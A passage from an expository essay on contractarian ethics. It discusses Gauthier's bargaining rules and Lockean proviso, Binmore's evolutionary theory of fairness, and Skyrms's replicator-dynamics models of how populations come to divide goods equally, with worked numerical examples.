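The weak step in the argument is the inference from equal rationality to equal fractions. Ann could also follow a general policy, such as Nash's rule, and recommend it to everyone. Suppose Ben proposes 8/3 for Ann and 19/9 for himself, while Ann proposes 3 for herself and 2 for Ben. She would give up a sixth of her proposed gain by accepting his proposal, while he would give up only a tenth of his by accepting hers. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen held that the bargainer who would lose the smaller fraction should give way, and bargaining on that principle leads to Nash's solution. Ben can answer that he has already given up more of his original claim. Each of them applies one measure of concession to both parties, and self-interest doesn't determine which measure they should use.

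A further objection applies to both solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint which contractarians cannot derive from rationality. Equally rational people in matching positions don't always do best by acting alike. If a telephone call is cut off, one should ring back and the other should wait. In the division game, a split of one third and two thirds is an equilibrium even when the players are equally rational. Thrasher also objects to using symmetry to guarantee that a bargain has a unique solution. Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that symmetry follows without moral assumptions once we correctly understand the contractarian question, which is what ideal agents would agree on if they deliberated about how to organize society. Even if Thoma is right, symmetry cannot settle the choice between Nash and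 Kalai-Smorodinsky, because both satisfy it. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* describes this as a general difficulty for contractarians, who struggle to find principles that are both morally appealing and the only ones consistent with prudence. It finds the same difficulty in Moehler's theory, even though Moehler limits the theory to cases of deep and persistent conflict.

In 1993 Gauthier gave up minimax relative concession for Nash's solution. By 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had changed his mind again. He no longer thought of the problem as a bargain between maximizers, and he proposed a principle of maximin proportionate gain. A person's potential gain is the difference between their cooperative minimum, which includes none of the benefits of cooperation, and their cooperative maximum, which includes all the benefits they could possibly get. Their proportionate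 gain is their actual gain divided by their potential gain. Under this principle, people should choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible.

For Ann the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 3½. At 8/3 she gains 5/3 out of a possible 5/2, or two thirds, and Ben also gains two thirds at 19/9. So the new principle gives Ann and Ben the same outcome as in 1986, by a different argument. Gauthier no longer has to show that hard bargainers would stop at this point, because the parties already want an efficient outcome and need only choose among several. But it is harder to see why self-interest should lead them to equal proportions, so the principle looks more like an attractive idea of fairness.

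### The Lockean proviso

Any of these rules can give terrible results from a terrible starting point. Gauthier made this point against his own theory in 1979 with a story about two islands. The Purple People have built a just and prosperous society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples could exterminate the Greens without any serious risk of retaliation. One Purple party argues that the baseline for a bargain is what would happen without one, and that without one the Purples would do best to kill the Greens and take what they have. There is then nothing to bargain about. Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples felt nothing for the Greens, but he admitted that he could not answer the argument without something like a "Lockean proviso", which he had not derived. (People who are too weak to bargain raise wider problems,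 which come later.)

Gauthier (1986) tries to supply it in *Morals by Agreement*. John Locke allowed people to take land from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others, and Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier's proviso bans people from bettering their own situation by worsening that of others. Torek (1994) explains in *Liberties, Not Rights* that this is weaker than Nozick's version, because it allows people to harm others when they could not otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves. Gauthier measures "better" and "worse" against what each party could have expected in the other's absence. Ann and Ben can each get 1 by taking, whether or not the other is there, so their disagreement point satisfies the proviso.

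A person can do great harm without violating the proviso. In an example that Torek takes from Gauthier, someone upstream dumps waste in a river and harms someone downstream. If the two have no other dealings, the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream, and so has not violated the proviso. If they trade, the pollution reduces the victim's catch of fish and makes the victim buy more from the polluter, who therefore profits from the damage and has to pay compensation.

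The proviso also prevents threats from changing the disagreement point. If Ben could threaten to leave Ann with 0 instead of 1 should their talks fail, without losing anything himself, the disagreement point would move to 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben. Minimax relative concession would then give Ann about 2.21 and Ben about 2.26, instead of 2.67 and 2.11, so Ben would gain without having to carry out his threat. The proviso rules this out by keeping the disagreement point at 1 for each.

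### The coerced worker

The case is harder when the coercion has already begun. A landowner beats a man to make him work the fields, then offers to stop if the man will work voluntarily. Both could gain, because beating and guarding a worker is wasteful. Each would have 3 bushels of grain a week if they had nothing to do with each other. Under forced labour the owner has 7 and the worker has nothing, counting his injuries as lost grain. If he worked willingly, they would have 10 to divide.

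| | Owner | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| **No dealings with each other** | 3 | 3 |
| **Forced labour** | 7 | 0 |
| **Bargain that starts from forced labour** | 8½ | 1½ |
| **Bargain that starts from no dealings** | 5 | 5 |

Here Gauthier's rule and Nash's rule both split the gain equally, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If forced labour is the starting point, the bargain leaves the worker with half of what he would have had if he had never met the owner. The proviso rules out that starting point because the owner has bettered himself by worsening the worker's situation.

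Gauthier excludes such gains for several reasons. First, the worker accepted 1½ bushels only to escape the beatings, so he has no good reason to keep the bargain once they have stopped. Torek describes how Gauthier uses this argument against the economist James Buchanan. In Buchanan's model, a scarce good falls from the sky on two people, who spend effort on robbing each other and defending themselves. They then bargain from the resulting distribution, so the better robber collects a kind of tribute for giving up robbery. Gauthier replies that the threat to go back to robbery is unreal, since neither would benefit from it. Paying tribute would also encourage others to rob first and bargain later. Gauthier likewise rejects the economist John Harsanyi's starting point, which is what the parties would get if each carried out their most effective threat. *An Analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about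 Morals* quotes a more general reason: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

These reasons explain why the worker should refuse 1½ bushels, but not why the owner should offer him 5. The owner has 7 under forced labour and would have 5 under the fair bargain, so he does better by continuing the beatings, and his threat to resume them is real. The fair bargain is in his interest only if coercion uses up so much that he is left with less than 5. According to Torek, Gauthier claims that it is rational to accept the proviso only insofar as one expects to benefit from cooperating. An owner who needs other people's trust may expect to benefit, but one with a cheap and loyal army may not.

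### Whether the proviso is a moral premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting dilemma for contractarians in general. If they place no limits on the starting point, the outcome may be, in Rawls's phrase, "to each according to his threat advantage". If they impose moral limits, they rely on a morality that the agreement was supposed to produce. As *An Analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about Morals* points out, Gauthier treats rights as the basis of the agreement and not as something the parties agree on, so in this respect he is less of a contractarian than Buchanan. Gauthier would say that the proviso needs no separate moral support because rational people accept it for the sake of cooperation, but the case of the coerced worker shows that not everyone would accept it for that reason.

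In a footnote, Torek notices a related difficulty. When Gauthier defends minimax relative concession, he says that a bargainer with a larger stake is under more pressure to agree. But that pressure comes from the fear that the talks will fail, which seems to be the kind of threat Gauthier rejects in Buchanan's account. Most people see a moral difference between threatening to beat someone and threatening to walk away, but a purely self-interested bargainer would care only about how much he could lose from each threat. The proviso also does not protect someone whose desperation nobody caused, such as the farmer who cannot survive a drought without the shared well.

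The proviso may also protect less property than Gauthier thinks. He argues that if someone seizes a crop I have grown, she betters herself through my labour and leaves me worse off than I would have been without her, which violates the proviso. Torek replies that if I took the best land and left her poorer soil, seizing part of my crop may only restore her to the position she would have had without me. Gauthier also imagines Eve, who fences off part of an island and farms it so productively that everyone benefits. Torek answers that another islander could still take some of her produce without violating the proviso if he compensated her for her labour and for the use she had planned, even if she would have asked a higher price. I think Torek is right that the proviso gives people many liberties to use things and few rights to exclude others. This objection doesn't undermine Gauthier's rule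 for dividing gains, but it means his bargainers would start with much less property.

### An agreement that nobody made

Even if the terms and the starting point are fair, no one ever made this bargain. Hume's objection to theories of a historical contract was that our ancestors' consent does not bind us. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts was that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Suppose Ann would gladly have paid to insure her barn against fire last spring, but nobody offered her a policy, and the barn did not burn down. No insurer can now bill her on the grounds that she would have signed.

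Gauthier answers that the imaginary bargain is a thought experiment for finding out what practical rationality requires, and that it does not bind people as a promise does. When Ann meets Ben, she has to decide which joint plans to go along with, and she can use the bargain to work out which are fair enough for rational people to accept and keep to. Her reason to do her part is the one Gauthier gives for being a constrained maximizer.

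This answers Dworkin only if that argument for constraint succeeds and Ann's actual partners judge plans by roughly the same standard. In 2013 Gauthier added that, since nobody can hold the bargaining session, a society comes closest to being a voluntary association by living by the terms it would produce. The ideal is attractive, but a purely self-interested person need not share it.

In his lecture, Gauthier also says that people can use moral principles effectively only if the principles are fairly simple and already established in social practice, because cooperators have to anticipate one another's choices. If the people around Ann and Ben all expect both parties to give every time, Ben has little to gain by insisting on his right to take one time in nine, so existing custom largely determines their terms.

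## Binmore's theory of fairness as a way of choosing among equilibria

If existing custom largely settles the terms on which people cooperate, a theory of fairness should explain where that custom comes from. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, looks to evolution for an explanation.

The theory does not need constrained maximizers. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, compares searching for rational cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to asking why strong swimmers drown when their feet are set in concrete. He thinks people seldom face such a game. Ann and Ben will usually meet again, and what each does today affects how the other behaves tomorrow.

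### The game of life

Binmore calls the repeated game that people play throughout their lives the "game of life". Physics, biology and technology fix its rules, so nobody can break them. Laws, which people can break, are part of how a society plays the game. Police officers and judges are players too, and in the long run they do their duty only if it suits them. Since nobody stands outside the game to enforce agreements, any arrangement that lasts must be an equilibrium. A social contract, in Binmore's sense, is the set of common understandings that keeps a society at one equilibrium.

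Reciprocity makes cooperative equilibria possible. Vampire bats are Binmore's simplest example. A bat is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one, but much more readily if that roostmate has helped it before. Diamond traders in Antwerp hand stones to one another without written contracts, because anyone suspected of cheating loses access to the market. Friends and neighbours use much smaller penalties, such as a gruff greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away, and they often punish one another without noticing.

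### The folk theorem

The folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, describes how much cooperation repetition can support. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Suppose a game is repeated indefinitely, the players care enough about later rounds, and they can see what the others have done. Then nearly any average payoffs that they could produce together, and that give each player more than her minimax payoff, are the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

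In the proof, the players follow a pattern of play that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others punish that player by holding them to the minimax payoff from then on. The worst Ben can do to Ann is to take in every round. Her best reply is to take as well, which gives her 1. Ben is in the same position, so each has a minimax payoff of 1, the same as the disagreement payoff.

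Suppose Ann and Ben both follow the trigger strategy, so that both take forever once either has taken. Let each round count for *w* times as much as the one before. The weight *w* reflects both impatience and the chance that they will not meet again. All later rounds together then count for *w*/(1 − *w*) times as much as the present one. By taking, Ann gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Ben also gains 1 now, but he loses only 1 in every later round. Each of them keeps giving if the later losses at least equal the gain:

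- Ann: 2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, so *w* ≥ 1/3
- Ben: *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, so *w* ≥ 1/2

If *w* is one half or more, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to give. Neither has to resist a temptation, because neither gains by cheating. The punishment is self-enforcing too, since someone who expects the other to take does best by taking.

Many other arrangements are also stable. Ann could always give while Ben takes in every fourth round, for an average of 9/4 each. This requires more patience, with *w* at about 0.61 or above, because Ann must be willing to give in the round before Ben's turn to take. Or Ben could always give while Ann gives in three rounds out of five, for averages of 3.4 and 1.2. Taking in every round remains an equilibrium. So the difficult question for Binmore is which equilibrium people will settle on.

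A leader could choose an equilibrium for everyone, but Binmore holds that our foraging ancestors had no leaders. A convention could also select one, as when everyone in Britain drives on the left. Drivers don't care which side they use as long as everyone uses the same one, whereas Ann and Ben disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Binmore's theory, fairness is the convention that settles such disagreements when there is no leader and no time to haggle.

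### How an original position could evolve

Binmore thinks all the fairness norms people actually use have the structure of Rawls's original position, where people choose terms from behind a veil of ignorance. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* quotes his claim that people who judge fairness implicitly work out what they would agree to if "their identities would be reassigned at random after the negotiation was over". He has in mind small matters, such as who goes first through a door or how much each guest takes of a popular dish. People don't have to imagine the negotiation, since Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, says only that evolution produces the outcome such a bargain would have reached.

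Binmore's account of how this came about begins with food sharing. Suppose Ann and Ben forage separately and share on days when only one of them finds anything. Neither knows in advance who will be lucky, so when they agree on how to share, each has to consider what it would be like to come home with nothing. They are already choosing behind a veil of ignorance, although it hides only their future luck.

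Such sharing would have started most easily within families. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s that evolution should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. A full cousin, for example, should count for one eighth as much as oneself. Family members therefore already had a way of weighing another person's gains against their own. Binmore suggests that people came to combine the two abilities, and to consider being someone else much as they would consider being unlucky themselves. They then extended the habit to outsiders by mistakenly treating them as kin. Most such mistakes would have died out, but some happened to produce an equilibrium among strangers and so survived.

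Binmore keeps each step small because he distrusts evolutionary stories that need one large, lucky mutation. But he presents much of the account as a guess. As far as anyone knows, the bats insure one another without imagining themselves in another bat's place, so the benefits of insurance do not by themselves explain why humans developed that ability.

### Why enforcement matters

Harsanyi, who devised the original position independently of Rawls, concluded that people in it would choose utilitarian terms, which maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst off. Binmore thinks Harsanyi is right if someone will enforce the agreement, but that people would choose something close to Rawls's terms if nobody will.

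Ann and Ben's game shows why. Suppose they count each other's units of utility equally and choose terms before learning which of them will be Ann. If both always give, the payoffs of 3 and 2 average 2.5, while an equal division gives each of them 9/4, or 2.25. If the agreement will bind them, both prefer the terms on which they always give. Without enforcement, as the economist Robert Sugden explains in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, either may demand a new draw of roles after learning who they are. Whoever turns out to be Ben gets 2 but could expect 2.5 from a new draw, so he asks for one. Under an equal division, neither has a reason to ask, because both roles receive the same payoff.

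The new draw is imaginary, and the real Ben cannot become Ann. His demand matters only if the people around him already accept that someone in his situation may appeal to the original position again.

Binmore's rule for agreements without enforcement is the *egalitarian bargaining solution*. It picks the efficient outcome at which:

(Ann's payoff − 1) / Ann's index = (Ben's payoff − 1) / Ben's index

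The indices are Binmore's *social indices*, the weights a culture uses to compare one person's gains with another's. Only their ratio matters. If the two indices are equal, Ann and Ben must gain equally. When Ann always gives and Ben gives with probability *b*, she gets 3*b* and he gets 3 − *b*. These payoffs are equal when *b* is 3/4, which gives the outcome (9/4, 9/4).

The utilitarian solution divides each person's payoff by their index and maximizes the sum. A larger index helps a person under the egalitarian rule but hurts them under the utilitarian one. If Ben's index were more than twice Ann's, the utilitarian rule would have him always give and her always take. Ann would get 4 and Ben 0, an outcome that only outside enforcement could sustain.

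Both rules can differ from Nash's solution, which Binmore treats as a prediction of what rational people would get by bargaining face to face. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reproduces Binmore's example of Adam and Eve, who can meet at any of ten places and get 4 and 2 if they fail to meet. With equal indices, each rule picks a different place:

| Rule | Adam gets | Eve gets | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
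|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian** | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| **Nash** | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| **Utilitarian** | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |

Binmore argues that our ancestors had no sophisticated means of enforcement when they acquired a sense of fairness, so the norms that evolved should be egalitarian. He finds support in the "equity law" of social psychology, which has the same form as his equation. According to this law, people think a division is fair if each person's gain is proportional to their worth.

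### Where the social indices come from

Within a family, kinship sets the indices. Strangers have no natural degree of kinship, so culture has to supply one, and people learn the indices by unconsciously imitating those they admire. Binmore compares fairness to language. He thinks all humans share the deep structure of fairness, and societies differ in their indices much as they differ in their languages.

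This lets the theory accommodate very different ideas of a fair share, but makes it harder to test, since some pair of indices will fit almost any efficient division that benefits both sides. Binmore therefore needs to predict the indices independently. According to his lecture, all well-established fairness norms should respond in the same direction to changes in need, effort, ability and status. He says, for instance, that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to receive a smaller share than someone of lower status. This bold prediction is hard to reconcile with one of his own examples, the poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table who dared not take too much of a favourite dish.

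*On the evolutionary origins of equity* notes that Ehud Kalai, who analysed proportional rules of this kind in 1977, thought it harder to find what the proportions should be. The paper answers that people can choose their partners, so someone with better offers elsewhere can insist on a larger share. This competition for partners fixes the proportions without a separate index.

Binmore expects that in the long run, if circumstances stay the same, social evolution will change people's views of one another's worth until the egalitarian solution coincides with Nash's. The ratio of the indices then equals the slope of the line from the disagreement point to Nash's solution. For Ann and Ben, this line runs from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and has a slope of 1/2. Ben's index therefore falls to half of Ann's, and people come to regard 3 for Ann and 2 for Ben as the fair outcome, instead of 9/4 each.

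In a settled society, then, fairness gives people what they could have got by hard bargaining, and many critics deny that this is fairness. The norm affects the outcome when circumstances change faster than the indices. Suppose a new tool raises what Ben gets from Ann's giving from 2 to 3, so that both giving now yields 3 each. Nash's solution moves to that point at once. But with the old indices Ann must still gain twice as much as Ben, so under the fair arrangement Ben always gives and Ann gives five times in seven. She gets about 3.29 and he about 2.14. Most of the benefit from the tool goes to Ann until opinions of Ben's worth adjust.

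### The evidence from hunter-gatherers

Binmore's main evidence for a universal deep structure comes from societies that lived entirely by hunting and gathering into the twentieth century. He reports that groups in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and the forests of South America had strikingly similar social contracts, in which they accepted no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Since these groups lived in different environments and had no contact with one another, he infers that the disposition behind their norms is probably innate.

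Binmore says that foragers hoard food when they think they can get away with it, so he does not claim that they are unselfish. In some societies, he says, people enforce fair shares by "tolerated stealing", in which one person grabs food from another with the group's approval. The group first laughs at offenders, then boycotts them and finally expels them. This is how people would behave if equal sharing were an equilibrium that the whole group enforces.

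Later anthropology supports the part about enforcement better than the part about equality. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, show that societies reputed to be egalitarian are often unequal in seven areas, including leadership, gender, material wealth and reproduction. They attribute the equality that does exist to people looking after their own access to resources, status and autonomy. People demand shares from those who have more, lower the standing of anyone who claims too much status, and move away from camps they dislike.

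Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, report similar evidence from an experiment with the Hadza of Tanzania, which tested whether people share food out of an intrinsic desire for fairness. According to Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*, 117 adults each received more or less food than an unnamed campmate and could then privately give or take some. Of those who started with more, only 40.9 per cent gave any away, and 30 per cent took more. Of those who started with less, 58.8 per cent took some.

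These results fit Binmore's view that foragers share because other people make them. They give less support to his claim that evolution wired the original position into human nature. If demands, mockery and the freedom to leave are enough to produce fairly equal shares, similar pressures could have led distant societies to similar customs without any innate rule of fairness. The experiment also fits poorly with Binmore's explanation that many people cooperate the first time they play a laboratory game because it triggers a habit from everyday life. Sharing food is an everyday habit among the Hadza, yet most of those who started with more did not share.

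Modern foragers also don't show directly how people lived in the distant past. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes scholars for generalizing about modern foragers and projecting these generalizations onto our earliest ancestors. Ślepowroński points out that most of Binmore's examples are societies that eat food within days of finding it, and that nearly all surviving foragers live where farming is difficult. Prehistoric people in richer places could have stored food and organized themselves differently. Binmore concedes that it is risky to treat modern foragers as models of prehistoric ones, and he has a further reason for caution because he thinks a social contract changes with the economy.

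### How closely people must watch one another

The folk theorem assumes that people find out who has cheated. In a two-person game Ann knows at once if Ben takes, but in a larger group a cheat may go unnoticed. Suppose someone with Ben's payoffs belongs to such a group and loses the benefits of cooperation only if caught. If the chance of being caught is *d*, honesty is worthwhile when *w* is at least 1/(1 + *d*). This threshold is 0.5 when detection is certain, 0.8 when the chance is one in four, and about 0.91 when it is one in ten. Mistaken accusations make matters worse, because they bring punishment on innocent people and destroy cooperation that was working.

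Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, builds a dilemma on this point. If foragers watched one another closely enough to deter selfish people from cheating, they also met often enough to bargain over terms. A sense of justice would then have been useless, and a disadvantage against people who simply pressed their own interests. If they watched one another less closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone. Seabright thinks the second situation is much more realistic, because hunting parties split up in the forest, and someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Even if someone saw the cheating, a selfish witness would punish it only if somebody else was watching the witness.

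Binmore replies that watching one's neighbours takes almost no effort in a small community, and says that his own neighbours in a village enjoyed it. He also says that people who keep treating an outcast as a friend soon lose standing themselves, so witnesses have a reason to punish. As for bargaining, he thinks fairness evolved before our ancestors could talk well enough to negotiate.

The last reply explains why our ancestors could not have used spoken bargaining, but not why they developed fairness, since many animals settle who eats first by dominance, which requires no language either. Binmore has to answer that our ancestors had already stopped tolerating dominant individuals, so his theory depends even more on the disputed evidence about early equality.

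Seabright's own solution is that evolution made people partly unselfish. Reciprocators return kindness and avenge cheating even when they don't benefit, so other people trust them. A few reciprocators can change how everyone behaves, because selfish people then find it worthwhile to build a reputation for reciprocating. Seabright suggests that laughter, which is hard to fake, may have evolved to show who is trustworthy. Binmore recognizes this as the idea behind Gauthier's translucent agents, and he answers that newspapers are full of examples of successful deceit.

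Binmore and Seabright are closer than their tone suggests. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. He also describes a model job market with eight employers and nine workers in which each player has a one-in-eight chance of being a committed reciprocator. In one equilibrium, everyone cooperates until the final round, when the selfish workers shirk. Cooperation in his model therefore also depends largely on a few reciprocators. But in Seabright's account moral motives help to enforce an equilibrium, whereas in Binmore's they mainly help people choose which one to play. Real motives probably don't divide so neatly. Seabright observes that employers ask referees whether a candidate is honest, and that few would hire someone whose honesty depended entirely on how well they monitored it.

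Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that folk-theorem equilibria are not dynamically stable when a game has several players, so a population that drifts away from one may never return. Binmore answers that no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could pass Gintis's test for stability. He expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria that give everyone the same payoffs. Such drift would sustain cooperation, but the folk theorem establishes only which equilibria exist, not that populations will drift in this way.

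### Using fairness in large societies

Binmore hopes that people will use the original position for large reforms as well as small everyday problems, but he does not say that they have a duty to. He regards his wish for a fairer society as a preference, and he thinks reformers succeed when enough people in or near power want the same thing. Reformers must start from the indices people already use, because nobody will accept a reform on grounds of fairness if its costs and benefits seem unfair by existing custom.

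Ślepowroński argues that the theory, even if true, undermines this hope. Binmore often warns against applying a norm outside the setting in which it evolved, yet he proposes to extend a rule for sharing food in small bands to nations of millions. He also does not compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as markets, hierarchies, reputation and formal law. Without this comparison, the theory may explain only why fairness feels natural. People who learn that their idea of a fair share reflects past differences in power may also stop trusting that idea. Ślepowroński takes this last worry from Cyril Hédoin, who doubts that people who accept Binmore's account would still have reason to think their beliefs about fairness are justified.

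Ślepowroński reasonably asks for a comparison with other mechanisms, but some of his examples are less damaging than they look. He notes that societies turn to a chain of command in emergencies, when coordination matters most. Binmore claims only that fairness evolved for situations where no dominant leader is available, so emergencies with a clear leader do not count against him. The problem of scale is harder to answer, because people in a small group share roughly the same indices and can see who breaks the rules, and neither is true in a large, divided country.

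Ślepowroński's remedy is for towns, associations and other small bodies to rely on fairness for matters such as who may use a shared resource and what each user owes. Markets, courts and central governments would handle larger problems and protect basic rights, so that a local idea of fairness could not become something like a caste system. This fits Binmore's account of where fairness came from, but it means giving up most of his ambition for large-scale reform.

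### Whether people need the original position at all

Sugden raises a more basic doubt in his comment on the lecture. Binmore lists drivers in heavy traffic among the people who use fairness to coordinate. In Sugden's experience, the driver who reaches a crossroads first goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects others to, and he resents queue-jumpers because they harm people who rely on it. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places. We can explain it without comparing the drivers' utilities or asking what they would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance.

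Binmore replies that he too believes social norms grow gradually through cultural evolution. Unlike Sugden and Skyrms, he thinks that fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about how they work. The crossroads rule is consistent with both views, because a driver who might arrive first or second could well have chosen it from behind a veil of ignorance. But since Binmore claims only that people behave as if they had bargained behind the veil, he needs to support his theory with cases where it predicts a different division from the one that simple imitation and habit would produce.

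## Skyrms's models of how populations settle on a social contract

Skyrms's models describe how imitation and habit can lead a population to a division without anyone bargaining or imagining being somebody else. *Evolution of the Social Contract* begins with the division game, in which two people have equal claims to a chocolate cake. Almost everyone would ask for half. When Nydegger and Owen had people divide a dollar, all of them split it evenly. Self-interest doesn't explain this, since unequal splits are equilibria too.

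A veil of ignorance may not explain equal division either. If a fair coin will decide who gets which piece, and both people care only about how much cake they can expect, a split of 99 and 1 is as good to them as equal halves. Rawls's choosers would prefer equal halves because they guard against the worst outcome, but Skyrms asks why both should be so pessimistic when only one of them can lose the toss. He instead studies what happens when people copy strategies that work.

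### How a strategy spreads

Replicator dynamics is a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Members of a very large population meet in random pairs and play a game. A strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The next generation may be children who inherit their parents' strategies, or people who imitate others' success. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, has culture and learning in mind as much as biology, and assumes nothing about genes.

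This example of the division game has ten units to share and three possible demands. Each cell gives the payoff of the person whose demand is on the left.

| | Partner asks for 3 | Partner asks for 5 | Partner asks for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Ask for 5** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Ask for 7** | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If a third of the population makes each demand, people who ask for 3 always get it, people who ask for 5 average 3.33, and people who ask for 7 average 2.33. The overall average is 2.89. The share who ask for 5 therefore rises from 33.3 per cent to 33.3 × 3.33/2.89, or 38.5 per cent, while the share who ask for 7 falls to 26.9 per cent. Because fewer people now ask for 7, asking for 5 succeeds more often, and a generation later 45.4 per cent do it. Eventually everyone asks for 5, and this state is stable because a newcomer who asks for 3 gets less than everybody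 else and one who asks for 7 gets nothing.

A greedier population can settle on a different outcome. Suppose 40 per cent ask for 3, 10 per cent for 5 and 50 per cent for 7. People who ask for 5 now average 2.5, against 2.85 for the whole population, so their share shrinks until none are left. Among the rest, asking for 3 always earns 3, and asking for 7 earns 7 times the share who ask for 3. These payoffs are equal when 3/7 of the population ask for 3 and 4/7 ask for 7, and everyone then averages 3. This mixture is stable too, because anyone who asked for 5 would succeed only with the 3/7 who ask for 3 and would average 2.14. But on average 4 of the 10 units are wasted, because two people who both ask for 7 get nothing and two who both ask for 3 leave 4 units unclaimed.

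If everyone makes the same demand, the only stable demand is half of the total. Where everyone asks for 6 out of 10, nobody gets anything, so someone who asks for 4 or less does better. Where everyone asks for 3, someone who asks for 4 does better. Asking for everything is technically an equilibrium, but it collapses once a few people ask for less and sometimes meet one another. A strategy's payoff depends on the strategies it meets and not on who uses it, which Skyrms calls the "Darwinian Veil of Ignorance".

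### How often equal division wins

The outcome depends on where a population starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points in a game with ten dimes, where players could demand any whole number of them.

| Where the population ended up | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| **Everyone asks for 5** | 62,209 |
| **Some ask for 4, the rest for 6** | 27,469 |
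| **Some ask for 3, the rest for 7** | 8,801 |
| **Some ask for 2, the rest for 8** | 1,483 |
| **Some ask for 1, the rest for 9** | 38 |

Populations settled on equal division about 62 per cent of the time. With larger or smaller coins, the figure stayed between 57 and 63 per cent. Alexander and Skyrms admit that this is a weak explanation of a norm that nearly everyone follows.

The economist Peyton Young showed that if people sometimes make random demands by mistake, and do so rarely enough, the population spends almost all its time at equal division in the very long run. But getting there may take extremely long. In the mixture of 4 and 6, two thirds of the population ask for 4 and one third ask for 6. Asking for 5 becomes worthwhile only when fewer than a fifth ask for 6. In a population of 10,000, at least 1,334 of those asking for 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same time.

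Equal division does much better if people tend to meet others like themselves. Suppose each person has a chance *e* of meeting someone with the same strategy, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In the mixture of 3 and 7, greedy people now meet one another more often and get nothing, so their share of the population falls until asking for 7 again yields an average of 3. A newcomer who asks for 5 can expect 5*e* from meeting others who ask for 5, and 15/7 from meeting modest people. The total exceeds 3 when *e* is above 6/35, or about 0.17, and fair people can then spread through the mixture. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, found a similar result when they simulated a game with demands of a third, a half and two thirds. At a correlation of 0.2, nearly every starting population ended in equal division.

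### Whether greedy people would meet one another

This result requires greedy people to meet one another more often than they would by chance, but they have good reason to avoid one another. D'Arms and colleagues point out that only fair people gain by seeking out their own kind. Modest people get their third from anyone, and greedy people get nothing from each other. When D'Arms and colleagues applied the correlation of 0.2 to fair players alone, the greedy-modest mixture came back. In the ten-unit game, greedy people then have no extra meetings with each other, so the mixture stays at 3/7 and 4/7, and a newcomer who asks for 5 averages only 2.71.

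The set of starting points leading to the mixture grew by about 67 per cent when greedy players avoided each other as skilfully as fair players found each other, and by roughly another 13 per cent when being choosy about partners reduced players' payoffs.

Skyrms justified the correlation by saying that in populations that do not disperse, people tend to meet others who use the same strategy. This is plausible if people inherit their strategies or learn them from their parents. But Skyrms also wanted his explanation to cover people who think about what to ask for, and a sensible person surrounded by people who ask for one third would ask for two thirds.

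Alexander and Skyrms offer a partial answer with a model in which players interact only with their neighbours, so nobody has to look for similar partners. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each played the ten-dime game with the eight players around them, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about sixteen generations on average, compared with forty-six for the replicator dynamics. It failed only when fewer than seventeen of the 10,000 players started out asking for 5.

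Fairness spreads here because fair players at the edge of a cluster earn more than the greedy players next to them. A player at the edge who asks for 6 faces three fair neighbours and gets nothing from them. Even if the other five all ask for 4, this player's total is 30, while the fair players across the edge have 35. Greedy players therefore switch to 5, and the cluster grows. Alexander and Skyrms also tested whether copying the best neighbour explained the result. When they gave every player a new random set of neighbours each generation, equal division won only about 68 per cent of the time, so the lasting neighbourhoods made the difference.

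Players on the grid cannot move, however. A greedy person who could move would go and live among modest people, which is the behaviour D'Arms and colleagues had in mind. Skyrms replied that his claim was deliberately modest, and that he had called his result only the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice. The grid shows that fairness can spread quickly among people who stay put and copy one another, but not that fairness was bound to evolve.

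### Why cooperation is hard to start

Before people can divide a good, they usually have to produce it. Elliott Wagner notes that standard bargaining models treat the good as a windfall. Skyrms deals with production separately, through the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

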